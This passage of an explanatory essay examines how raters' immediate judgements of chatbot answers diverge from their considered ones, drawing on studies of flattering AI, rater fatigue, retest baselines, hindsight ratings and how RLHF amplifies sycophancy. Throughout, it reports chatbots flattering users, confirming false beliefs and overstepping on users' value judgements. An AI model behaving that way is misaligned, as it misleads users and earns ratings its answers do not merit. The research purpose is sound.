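| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |

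People rated the flattering AI higher, even though it left them less willing to mend their relationship with the other person. They also called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as other raters said this of the critical AI. The flattering AI's replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, so raters lacked the information they needed to notice the slant.

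*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Science*, includes an added experiment with 801 people. The researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. This made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so labelling replies as AI-written is unlikely to protect anyone.

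The preference for flattery may be smaller than the 9% suggests. In the live conversations, the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would like being judged that harshly, and they might have rated a balanced reply higher than either version. Each participant also rated only one AI, so the experiments do not show anyone changing their mind about a response.

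Paid annotators usually judge replies to strangers. Participants also rated the flattering replies higher in the imagined quarrels, which come closest to this situation. But the participants were told to put themselves in the writer's place, which an annotator may not do.

Deliberation could help by bringing in the other person's account, or by reminding the rater that people ask for advice partly to hear what they have missed. Time alone might not be enough, because participants came away from the flattering AI more convinced they were right, and someone who feels that way may spend twenty minutes finding more reasons to agree with the AI.

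### Immediate wants and longer-term aims

A person can know all the relevant facts and still choose something they would advise themselves against. Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman describe this as a conflict between a "want" option that is attractive now and a "should" option that serves the person's longer-term interests. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (2009) found that customers of an online DVD rental service kept documentaries and similar films longer than action films. They had chosen both kinds, but put off watching the "should" films. In a 2010 study of an online grocer, the same researchers found that customers who ordered further ahead of delivery chose a larger share of foods such as vegetables and a smaller share of foods such as ice cream.

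Someone who rates a chatbot's answer as soon as they get it is closer to the customer choosing tonight's film than to the one ordering next week's groceries. Suppose a student asks for help with an essay due in the morning. One response writes the essay, and the other asks what the student thinks the argument should be. The student notices the relief that the finished essay brings. The cost comes at the exam, and although the student knows this perfectly well, it has little influence at midnight. A reminder of why they are taking the course might change the rating. (A student who wrongly believes that reading a finished essay teaches as much as writing one has made a mistaken forecast, and needs information instead.)

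Evidence of this conflict in ratings of AI responses is less direct. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who asked Claude to write messages to partners or relatives, sent them word for word, and came back upset because the messages hadn't sounded like them. One said, "I should have listened to my own intuition". A classifier found signs of such misjudged actions in 0.018% of ordinary conversations. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* reports that learners who saw their AI tutor as sycophantic tended to regulate their own studying less, depend more on the AI, and feel less autonomous. These are associations, and learners who already depended on the AI may have sought out an agreeable tutor.

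What people think they "should" choose is not always their considered judgement. Someone who watches an action film after a hard week may stand by that choice however long they reflect, and a resolution to watch documentaries may come more from guilt than from interest. One way to test this, suggested by the grocery study, is to ask people what sort of help they want before they urgently need it, and to ask afterwards whether they are glad they got it.

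### General priorities and the particular answer

Raters may also have a general priority but fail to apply it to the answer in front of them, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants broke rules they had endorsed.

The PRISM data allow a similar test for chatbots, because participants stated their priorities before rating any answers. Chen and colleagues let the weight that a person gives to an attribute depend on how important that person had said it was:

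weight for rater i = β + γ × S_i

Here β is the weight given by someone for whom the attribute has average importance. S_i is how important rater i called the attribute compared with that rater's own average, in standard deviations. If people apply their priorities, γ is positive, and someone who puts creativity far above everything else rewards creative answers more. Chen and colleagues measured each of seven attributes by a feature of the text, such as varied vocabulary for creativity, and found an average γ of 0.09 rating points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.25, so the true value could easily be zero.

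Most of the text features were poor stand-ins for the attributes, so this result may not mean that people ignored what they had just said they cared about. For example, participants did not see answers with more words of caution as safer. Chen and colleagues therefore tried measuring each attribute by how strong other participants had found the same chatbot on it. The average γ then rose to 0.93. It fell to −0.06 when they deliberately paired each priority with the wrong attribute.

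People therefore seem to favour chatbots that others rate highly on the qualities they themselves care about. This evidence is indirect, because the measure describes a chatbot's general reputation rather than the particular answer. Reputations for different qualities also overlap heavily, since a chatbot that seemed factual usually seemed helpful too. But the result suggests a different explanation for at least some bad ratings. A rater who values accuracy and gives top marks to a long, wrong answer may be applying that value faithfully to an answer that only looks accurate. A reminder that accuracy matters would not help this rater, who already believes they are rewarding it and needs instead to check the answer.

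Length is a clearer case of people not following their own stated wishes. Some participants asked for shorter answers in their written comments, but they rewarded length only modestly less than others did. Someone who made such requests one standard deviation more often than average gave length a weight 0.78 points lower, against an overall figure of 5.56, and so still clearly preferred longer answers. Such a person may have wanted brevity only on certain questions. Or they may have wanted it in general but not applied the wish when a fuller answer was on the screen, in which case showing them their own earlier comment might help.

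Asking raters for their reasons would not reveal this. The reasons participants gave for choosing an answer closely matched how they had perceived it, but were very weakly related to measurable features such as length. A rater who says "I chose this because it was informative" is probably sincere, but the developer still doesn't know what made the answer seem informative.

### Beliefs about the system being trained

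Some labels depend on what the rater believes the AI can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, illustrate this with a car that can take a quick route along a cliff edge or a slower one further inland. A rater who watches videos of both drives may prefer the quick one because nothing went wrong. But the car will learn from that preference, and if it steers less precisely in future, it may go over the edge. The better route therefore depends on how well the car will drive after training, which the videos do not show.

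To test whether such beliefs affect labels, the researchers asked people to compare 15 pairs of simulated driving videos. All the driving was legal, but one car in each pair was faster and had less margin for error. Beforehand, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched nothing. Excluding inattentive participants left 46 people in each group for analysis.

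People who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants said they were extremely confident about.

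Ideally, raters should have accurate beliefs about how an agent will behave, rather than assume the worst. In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid with a prize at one square and a cliff at two others, using labels from simulated raters with different beliefs about how often the agent would move at random. When the agent never moved at random, labels from raters who expected perfect moves led to an average return of 7.9, compared with 3.5 for raters who expected random moves half the time. When the agent did move at random half the time, the raters who expected perfect moves did worse, with an average return of −8.5 compared with −7.4. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four rates of random movement tested.

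No one in these experiments judged a text, but the business-plan rater might have a similar belief. A rater who thinks a chatbot would surely have mentioned a fatal shortfall would see no need to open the table. This rater lacks information about the AI rather than about the company, and developers could supply it by telling raters about the system's known weaknesses.

### Fatigue and distress

A rater may judge differently at the end of a session than at the start. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) gives examples from a dataset in which 2,571 people each labelled 200 images. Overall accuracy was high, at 94.9%, but one person was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved early on, declined in the second half, and then partly recovered. The researchers picked these people because their accuracy changed so much, so the examples show that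 drift happens but not how common it is.

A subtler sign is repetition. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. At first, they gave the same label about 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row on average. By the sixth and seventh batches, this had risen to between 1.7 and 1.9, which means the chance that a label repeated the previous one rose from roughly 30% to roughly 45%. The trend was clear for two of the three people, and agreement between the annotators fell most steeply in the same late batches. This fits with fatigue, but three people is a very small sample, and neither image labels nor sentiment labels are preferences between two answers.

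Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer responses that comfort at once and put off any advice. Raters sometimes read conversations about abuse or suicide, and may also spend part of their time labelling violent material for safety filters. If they are right, a chatbot trained on these raters' labels would learn to reassure distressed users for longer than those users, or the raters themselves, would think wise when calmer.

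The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, where public reports describe repeated exposure to disturbing material, high daily workloads and little support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit to look for the bias, but do not claim that it exists in any deployed model. One prediction is that a rater's preference for comforting responses grows with the amount of distressing material they have read, which only companies with records of individual raters can test. Another is that the resulting models would be unusually comforting when users describe a crisis but not when they ask neutral questions, which outsiders can check. A company could also have raters repeat some comparisons after a period away from distressing work, though a single night's rest would be a poor test if the strain has built up over months.

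### Which causes push raters the same way

Shifts shared by many raters matter most for training, because collecting more labels does not remove them. The table sorts the causes by the kind of failure and by whether they are likely to push many raters in the same direction.

| Cause | Main kind of failure | What might change the judgement | Shared direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface cues | Missing information | Comparing the content claim by claim | Yes, at least for length |
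| Unchecked claims | Missing information | Looking things up | Where the same claim misleads everyone |
| Flattery | Misapplied values and missing information | The other side of the story, or a reminder of why people ask for advice | Yes, towards agreement |
| Immediate wants | Misapplied values | A reminder of longer-term aims | Where the same relief tempts most people |
| Unapplied priorities | Misapplied values | The rater's own earlier statement | Less likely, since priorities differ |
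| Beliefs about the AI | Missing information | Facts about what it can do | If raters get the same wrong impression |
| Fatigue | Temporary state | Asking after a rest | Unclear; it may only add noise |
| Distress | Temporary state | Asking after time away from the work | Possible, but untested |

The evidence that raters lean the same way is strongest for length. Chen and colleagues found that participants gave length an average weight of 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17, both on a scale adjusted for how widely each person spread their ratings. If the weights follow a bell curve, about nine in ten participants rewarded longer answers. A single set of weights for everyone correctly predicted which of two answers a participant would rate higher in 65.8% of cases, and adding people's stated priorities did not improve this.

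Flattery can shift users' first judgements in the same direction even when they want to hear opposite things. One user may want to hear that they were right to leave a job, and another that they were right to stay. A reward model can learn from both users' labels to score agreement with the user highly, even though the labels conflict about jobs.

A shared shift can survive even if it affects only a minority of labels. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's notation, let p₀ be the chance that an unaffected rater prefers a comforting response, f the share of labels that come from affected raters, and δ the amount by which the chance rises for them. The share of all labels that favour the comforting response is then

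p = p₀ + fδ

If 20% of the labels come from affected raters and the effect is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. These values are illustrative, but the same arithmetic applies to any of the causes in the table, whether or not the raters influence one another.

Shared working conditions make such a shift harder to detect. Suppose that 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgements of people in the same group. According to a standard formula from survey statistics, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. With 1,000 independent raters, the standard error on an even split would be about 1.6 percentage points, so a shift of three points would be barely detectable. With 48, the standard error would be about 7 points, and the same shift would be too small to detect even though it would still be present in the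 labels.

Agreement between raters doesn't rule out a shared bias either, because raters with the same bias also tend to agree with one another. To detect the bias, developers would have to vary its suspected cause, for example by giving the same comparison to some raters with the cash table open and to others without it, or to the same raters at the beginning and end of a shift.

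## Measuring the difference between first and later judgements

Suppose 100 raters compare the two reviews of the business plan, think about them for a while, and compare them again a week later. If 23 of them now prefer the other review, reflection may have changed many minds, but raters also often give different answers to the same question for no particular reason. To interpret the 23 *reversals*, researchers need to know the *retest baseline*, which is the share of raters who would have switched without any added deliberation.

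### Ways to collect two judgements

The most direct design has each rater compare two responses quickly, go through a deliberation procedure, and then compare them again. This shows which raters changed their minds and in which direction. However, the second answer may depend on the first. A rater who remembers picking A may pick it again to save effort or to avoid looking careless. Researchers can make this less likely by hiding the first answer, swapping the responses' positions on the screen, and mixing the pair in with new pairs, though raters may still remember a striking response.

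Using separate groups prevents raters' memory of their first answer from affecting their second. Researchers randomly assign some raters to answer quickly and others to answer after deliberating. Suppose 60% of the quick group and 45% of the slow group pick A. Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the 15-point difference to the procedure, apart from sampling error, but the difference doesn't show how many individuals would have switched. That share could be anywhere from 15%, if everyone who switched went from A to B, to 95%, if 55% of raters went from A to B and 40% went from B to A.

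It is also hard to make the quick group answer quickly. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, reviews a dispute over an experiment in which people decided how much money to put into a shared pot. Rand and colleagues reported in 2012 that people under time pressure gave more than people who had to wait, but their analysis left out participants who missed the deadline. Tinghög and colleagues objected that these participants may differ from the rest, and found no overall effect in five studies that kept everyone. Rand and colleagues then reanalysed their data with everyone included and still found the effect.

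Leaving people out may not have caused that result, but it could easily distort a study of raters. A study that discards answers taking more than a minute probably discards the raters who opened the cash table. Capraro also points out that people can start deliberating on the instruction screen, before the timing begins.

The two-response method, which Thompson, Turner and Pennycook introduced in 2011, collects both answers in one sitting. People first answer under time pressure or while holding something in memory, such as a string of digits. They then answer again without these constraints. Because the answers are only moments apart, people's views have little time to change for unrelated reasons. A dataset of fast and slow judgements from Evans's project uses a similar idea.

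The short gap also puts pressure on people to stay consistent with the answer they have just given. Capraro suggests adding a control group that gives only the deliberate answer, a remedy from Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys (2019). Suppose 40% of people choose response B on their second try, but 50% choose it in the control group. Giving a first answer then seems to have kept some people from switching to B, and the two-response group understates the effect of deliberation by about ten percentage points.

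### Subtracting the retest baseline

The *excess reversal rate* is the share of raters who switch after deliberation, minus the share who switch when researchers simply ask again:

E = R_d − R_0

Here R_d is the reversal rate after deliberation and R_0 is the retest baseline.

In a hypothetical study, 800 raters each compare the two reviews of the business plan, then repeat the comparison a week later. Half of them, chosen at random, form the deliberation group and get twenty minutes with the cash table before they answer again. The other half, the retest group, answer again at their usual pace. In the deliberation group, 92 of 400 raters (23%) switch, compared with 60 of 400 (15%) in the retest group. The retest rate estimates how many raters would have switched without the extra deliberation, so the researchers attribute only the excess reversal rate of 8 percentage points to deliberation.

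Even with 800 raters, the estimate is fairly rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 13 points. With 100 raters in each group, the interval would run from about −3 to 19, so the researchers wouldn't be able to rule out that deliberation had no effect.

The excess reversal rate also doesn't show which way people changed their judgements. The table gives two possible results for the deliberation group, per 100 raters.

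| Group | A to B | B to A | All reversals | Net movement to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retest only | 8 | 7 | 15 | 1 |
| Deliberation, mostly one direction | 17 | 6 | 23 | 11 |
| Deliberation, both directions | 12 | 11 | 23 | 1 |

The excess is 8 points in both cases. In the mostly one-directional case, quick labels overstate the support for A, and collecting more of them will not correct this. In the other case, deliberation changed individual labels but hardly changed the total, so a reward model trained on the considered labels would learn much the same gap between A and B as one trained on the quick labels. Researchers should therefore report the net movement alongside the excess.

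The subtraction assumes that the two groups differ only in deliberation. They need to judge the same pairs after the same interval, and raters should be assigned to the groups at random. The subtraction also assumes that random errors are as common after deliberation as in an ordinary retest, which is harder to guarantee.

Suppose each rater leans towards one review but gives the opposite answer by mistake about 8% of the time. Two answers from the same rater will then differ in about 15% of cases, even if nobody's leaning changes. If the error rate stays the same after deliberation, a reversal rate of 23% means that about 11% of raters changed their leaning. This is more than the 8-point difference between 23% and 15% because errors also hide some real changes.

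If careful reading removes all errors from the second answer, the same 23% reversal rate means that about 18% of raters changed their leaning. But if twenty minutes with a spreadsheet tires raters enough to raise their error rate to 18%, the reversal rate could reach 23% without anyone changing their leaning.

Researchers can narrow this down by having the deliberation group repeat the procedure. If raters make no errors after deliberating and their views don't change, their two considered judgements will always match. With an error rate of 18%, the two judgements would differ about 29% of the time.

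### Repeated choices about kidneys

The retest baseline depends heavily on the question. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had been waiting. Participants answered 60 questions per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their features rearranged so that people were less likely to recognise the questions.

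The larger of two studies by Boerstler and colleagues analysed answers from 52 people. In three easy cases, more than 99% of all answers favoured the same patient, and individuals almost always repeated their own choice. In three controversial cases, people departed from their own usual choice 12% to 14% of the time on average. Only five people were consistent in all six cases. Across both studies, the researchers put the rate of departure in controversial cases at around 10–18%.

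These figures are lower than a retest baseline would be, because they compare each answer with the person's usual choice rather than with another single answer. If someone picks one patient 86% of the time, two of their answers chosen at random will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Since some participants were much more consistent than others, the study's averages imply a baseline of roughly 20% for the controversial cases and under 2% for the easy ones.

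The baseline therefore has to come from the same pairs that raters deliberate about, or from equally difficult ones. If 23% of raters switch on a controversial pair whose baseline is 20%, the excess is 3 points. Subtracting an easy pair's 2% baseline instead would inflate it to 21.

Careless clicking does not seem to explain much of the instability. After each choice, participants in the larger study had to confirm which patient would get the kidney, and they went back less than 2% of the time.

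Haste does not explain much of the instability either. Average stability was 93.1% across all answers to the repeated questions and 92.1% across answers that took at least nine seconds. For the controversial cases, the correlation between a participant's average response time and their stability was −0.16 (p = .05), so response time accounted for less than 3% of the variation in stability. The smaller study found no significant correlation.

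Slower answers were slightly less stable, the opposite of what one might expect. In one controversial case, answers took 9.1 seconds on average when they matched the person's usual choice and 13.7 seconds when they didn't.

A likely explanation is that close calls are both slow and unstable. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature, then used those weights to calculate how far apart the two patients were for that person. Choices were less stable when the patients were closer, with a correlation of 0.43 between the size of the gap and stability in the controversial cases.

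Extra time may still help. Participants chose how long to take, and usually took less than ten seconds, so the study provides little evidence about what twenty minutes and new information would do. But it does suggest that developers can't find the considered judgements in their existing data by picking out the slow ones, because many of those will come from raters who struggled to decide.

Some of the instability was in how people weighed the features. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared its predictions with those of the models for the same person's other sessions. On average, two sessions' models made the same prediction about 80% of the time. Models fitted to the answers of an artificial participant who always followed one fixed rule agreed only 89% of the time, because 60 answers aren't enough to determine a rule exactly. So about 11 of the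 20 percentage points of disagreement would be expected even from a perfectly consistent person, and the remaining 9 or so can be attributed to real people's inconsistency.

### Answers without a stable view behind them

A high retest baseline can come from raters who find a choice close, or from raters who have no real opinion but answer anyway. The political scientist Philip Converse introduced the term "non-attitudes" for such answers in 1964, after finding that many people's answers to the same policy question at different times were almost uncorrelated. People may answer without an opinion to be cooperative or to avoid appearing ignorant.

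*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check for such answers before deciding how to combine ratings. It divides ratings into four categories.

| Category | How the answer arises | How to detect it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no view but has to answer | Ask the same question later and look for a different answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
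| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Change the wording but keep the meaning | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the task, or groups of raters understand the criteria differently | Look for illogical answers, or compare how groups use the criteria | Fix the form or screen raters |
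| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view | Look for steady answers across times and wordings | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in the PRISM ratings, which run from 1 to 100, where the same person had rated an identical exchange more than once and given scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, 4 (9%) as measurement artefacts, and 1 as a genuine view that had not yet settled.

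One participant rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that this answer could seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what the participant had in mind.

The 57% is a share of large inconsistencies, so it doesn't mean that most ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of which content gives people something to prefer. Their finding that every inconsistency about generic content was a non-attitude follows largely from how they defined the category. The person who rated the greeting may have had a mild preference about its tone and been careless with the scale.

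To study how wording affects ratings, the researchers used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful a request to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's ratings of the two requests differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version.

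It's not clear how much of the 16.7% is due to wording. Some people would presumably have given a different score even to an identical request, but nobody rated the same wording twice, so we can't estimate how many and subtract them. Some may also have seen a difference in meaning that the researchers did not.

Consistency checks have a more basic limitation. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that these checks cannot detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developers meant something else. The checks also miss a rater who reliably prefers the longer answer but would drop that preference after comparing the contents. Because this rater gives the same answer every time, the preference appears genuine. A developer who keeps only stable labels could therefore remove a lot of noise and still keep the shared errors that reflection would correct.

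Removing inconsistent raters can also change the overall result. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The scale may explain part of the difference in scores, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the reason, filtering gives more influence to people who see more harm, and their judgements are not obviously better considered.

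A cheaper first step is to repeat a small share of the questions, which Ghafouri and colleagues suggest setting at 5%. In a set of 10,000 comparisons, that means 500 repeats, enough to estimate a retest baseline of 15% to within about three percentage points if the repeats are independent. Developers would still need separate estimates for easy and difficult pairs.

### Rating an answer again after using it

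A rater who repeats a comparison may have learned nothing new since the first judgement. A *hindsight judgement*, by contrast, is made after seeing the real or simulated consequences of a response. Some researchers simulate the consequences for raters. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to collect ratings after people had used the answers in their own lives.

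BITE is a browser extension that works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a conversation is about one of nine topics, such as travel or homework, a pop-up prompts the user to rate it on five-point scales. The extension then searches Gmail for an email that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, such as a hotel booking after a conversation about a trip. When it finds one, it shows the user the earlier conversation with a summary of their related activity, and prompts them to rate the conversation again.

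Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. The table shows how the ratings changed.

| Quality rated | Ratings that changed | Rose | Fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
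| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

People rated the answers lower the second time on all five qualities tested, but only the fall in trust reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only just. If none of the five had really changed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 23% chance of at least one p-value below .05. A standard correction for five tests requires a p-value below .01, and the p-value for trust was not that low.

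The 71 second ratings also came from only eight people, about nine each. If one student had a bad week with ChatGPT and lowered ten ratings, those ten changes would mostly reflect one person's experience. The p-values suggest that the statistical test partly accounted for this. All 29 changed clarity ratings fell, which would give a p-value far below .001 if each were independent. The reported .068 is what this kind of test gives, with a common approximation, when only four people change and all move in the same direction, so probably only about half the participants changed their clarity ratings.

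There was no retest group, so nobody knows how many ratings would have changed if people had simply rated the same conversations again two days later. A clarity rating that starts at five out of five can only stay there or fall, and a harmfulness rating that starts at the bottom can only stay there or rise, so even random changes could look like a trend.

The follow-up may also have encouraged changes. As the researchers describe it, BITE asks users whether they would rate the conversation any differently after taking action. Someone who reads this may feel pressure to find something to revise, the opposite of the pressure in the two-response method.

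The selection of conversations also limits the result. Homework and assignments made up 69% of the captured conversations, and few were about relationships or careers. A student may not discover a mistake until a teacher marks the work, probably more than 44 hours later. The other 111 conversations never received a second rating, perhaps often because no matching email arrived. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that a matching email doesn't prove that the user acted on the answer.

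The interviews help explain why some people changed their ratings. One participant, an estate agent, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy after reading ChatGPT's description of it. A colleague replied that the policy was no longer in force, and the participant confirmed this elsewhere and lowered the rating. Another participant discussed a school project with a chatbot, then read several research papers and raised their ratings of the answer's relevance and accuracy. Both participants had new information from outside the conversation, which more time alone would not have provided.

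Gebreegziabher and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and the findings are more useful for testing the method than for estimating how often people change their minds. A larger study could randomly assign some users to rate a conversation again before they act on it, and others to do so afterwards. Ideally, both groups would wait equally long. Comparing the two groups would help separate the effect of consequences from the ordinary instability of ratings.

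### Thumbs-up before and after signs of action

*Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations and more than 500,000 that users had rated. It has far more data than the BITE study but no second ratings. Its classifier screened for potential distortion of a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the potential for severe distortion was rare in ordinary use. It appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Less severe cases were more common, especially in conversations about relationships. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

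These figures depend on the classifier, whose labels were within one level of human labels in more than 95% of test cases. That is a lenient standard because the scale has only four levels, from "none" to "severe". A one-level error between "mild" and "moderate" changes whether a conversation counts towards the 8%.

Flagged conversations had an above-average share of thumbs-up for all three kinds of potential distortion. The pattern also held across topics, so differences between topics such as relationship advice and programming don't fully explain it. The share fell below average where users had judged or acted against their own values, but not where they had adopted a false belief.

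The researchers compared different conversations and did not ask the same users to rate an answer before and after acting on it, so the results give neither a reversal rate nor a retest baseline. Anthropic's summary describes the pattern as reversing, but users who later expressed regret may have been less satisfied from the beginning, rather than changing their minds after they acted. Confirming the results would require a study more like BITE.

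### What regret can and cannot measure

Regret is an imperfect substitute for a second rating, because people can only regret mistakes they recognise. Its advantage is that it appears in ordinary conversations without anyone having to ask.

Someone who sends an AI-written message to an ex-partner may find out within minutes that it was a bad idea, if the ex-partner replies angrily or blocks them. The sender still has their own view of what they wanted to say and can compare the message with it.

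By contrast, a user who comes to believe falsely that colleagues are spying on them judges later events by that belief. If they confront a colleague who then avoids them, they may take the avoidance as further proof. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who treated each confirmation from Claude as evidence and built accounts that nothing could disprove. Some appeared to lose money or relationships as a result, but most continued to express their beliefs and showed no regret.

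The researchers could also see only one conversation at a time. A user might realise the mistake months later and never tell Claude, so the lack of regret in a transcript doesn't mean that the person never felt any. The number of visible regrets depends on three things:

visible regrets = mistakes × share who notice × share who say so

Suppose 1,000 users send messages that they would reject on reflection. If 60% notice and half of those say so in the conversation, researchers will find 300 expressions of regret. Suppose another 1,000 users adopt false beliefs. If only 5% notice and half of those say so, researchers will find 25. A developer who counted expressions of regret would conclude that false beliefs were a twelfth as common as bad messages, although the two were equally common.

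People can also regret a reasonable decision because a bad outcome makes it look foolish in hindsight. For example, a user may send an honest, well-judged message and regret it because the other person reacts badly, though that person might have reacted badly to any message.

Regret is a more useful measure for actions with quick, visible results than for beliefs. If a conversation left a user with a false belief, researchers would need to check the claim independently, show the user the findings, and ask for a new rating to learn whether the user still endorses the conversation. Even that might fail if the belief is a conspiracy theory and the user thinks the researchers are part of it.

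### Does a reward model share users' first reactions?

The ratings suggest that users often like potentially harmful conversations, but a thumbs-up doesn't directly change how a model behaves. *Who's in Charge?* therefore also tests a reward model (which it calls a preference model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations in which the assistant might overstep, for example because the user asks it to confirm a claim or tell them what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to make the assistant overstep. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and a language model judged which answers overstepped. If the user wanted Claude to settle a question of values, a direct verdict would count as overstepping, but helping the user think about their own values would not.

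To see which answers the reward model favours, the researchers used best-of-N sampling, which takes N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N gives the reward model more influence over the result, much as stronger training would. If the reward model favours answers that overstep, their share of the selected answers should rise as N grows.

Suppose that 30% of all answers overstep and a selector picks one of four (N = 4). A selector that avoids overstepping answers whenever possible would pick one only when all four overstep, about 0.8% of the time. A selector that picks an overstepping answer whenever there is one would do so about 76% of the time. The researchers included both of these extreme selectors for comparison.

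The real reward model fell between the two. Selecting answers by its scores had little effect on the share that overstepped, so it did not show the strong preference for such answers that users' thumbs-up ratings might suggest. But it also did little to steer the model away from them.

This result has three limitations. The researchers chose the conversations to provoke bad answers, so the conversations do not represent normal use. The language model that judged the answers sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference between them, and this inconsistency could have hidden a real preference in either direction. The reward model was also trained on more than thumbs-up ratings, so a model trained on those ratings alone might behave differently.

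No one asked people which of the 32 answers they would prefer on reflection, either. Some users may want a direct verdict and still be glad of it a month later. Researchers could test this by showing people pairs of the answers, recording a quick choice, and asking again after a specified deliberation procedure. A second group would make the choice twice without that procedure.

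## What training on immediate ratings does to a model

The reward model tested in *Who's in Charge?* had little effect on how often answers overstepped. Other reward models may favour whatever pleases raters at first. Even a slight preference of this kind can matter a great deal, because training can amplify it.

### How training widens a small gap

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out where training leads if it finds the best possible balance between a high reward and staying close to the original model:

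P_new(y) = P_old(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z

Here P_old(y) is the model's probability of writing response y before this stage, P_new(y) is the probability afterwards, and r(y) is the response's reward. β is the strength of the training, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model reviewing the founder's business plan writes a flattering review half the time and a critical one otherwise. As in the earlier example, quick judgements favour flattery by one point, and considered judgements favour criticism by the same margin. Training on the quick judgements multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(β). In the table, each kind of review scores 1 on the measure that favours it and 0 on the other.

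| Training strength β | Flattering reviews | Average learned reward | Average considered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

At β = 1, the model flatters 73% of the time, the same as the share of quick labels that favoured flattery. With stronger training, at β = 5, almost every founder gets a flattering review, although more than a quarter of the quick labels favoured criticism. The developers see the learned reward rise steadily but do not measure the considered value, which falls by the same amount.

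If raters would still favour the same response after checking, training on their quick labels raises both immediate ratings and considered value, which is why the method often works. The damage comes from cases where raters would reverse their preference after checking.

The effect also depends on how often the model flattered people before training. With weak training, the share of flattering reviews changes by roughly β × p × (1 − p) × the gap in reward, where p is the starting share. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model is largely safe from amplification if it is confident in its own answer whatever the user believes, because p is then close to zero. But strong training weakens this protection. In the business-plan example, a model that starts out flattering only 1% of founders would flatter about 60% at β = 5.

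Training can increase flattery even when the reward model gives criticism a higher average score. Suppose half of a model's reviews are critical and half are flattering. Every critical review scores 1. Nine in ten flattering reviews score 0, but the tenth is charming enough to score 5, giving flattering reviews an average of 0.5. Weak training (β = 0.1) lowers the share of flattery slightly, to 49%. At β = 1, the share rises to 85%, because the exponential gives the few highest-scoring responses most of the weight. Developers who compared only average scores would wrongly expect flattery to fall.

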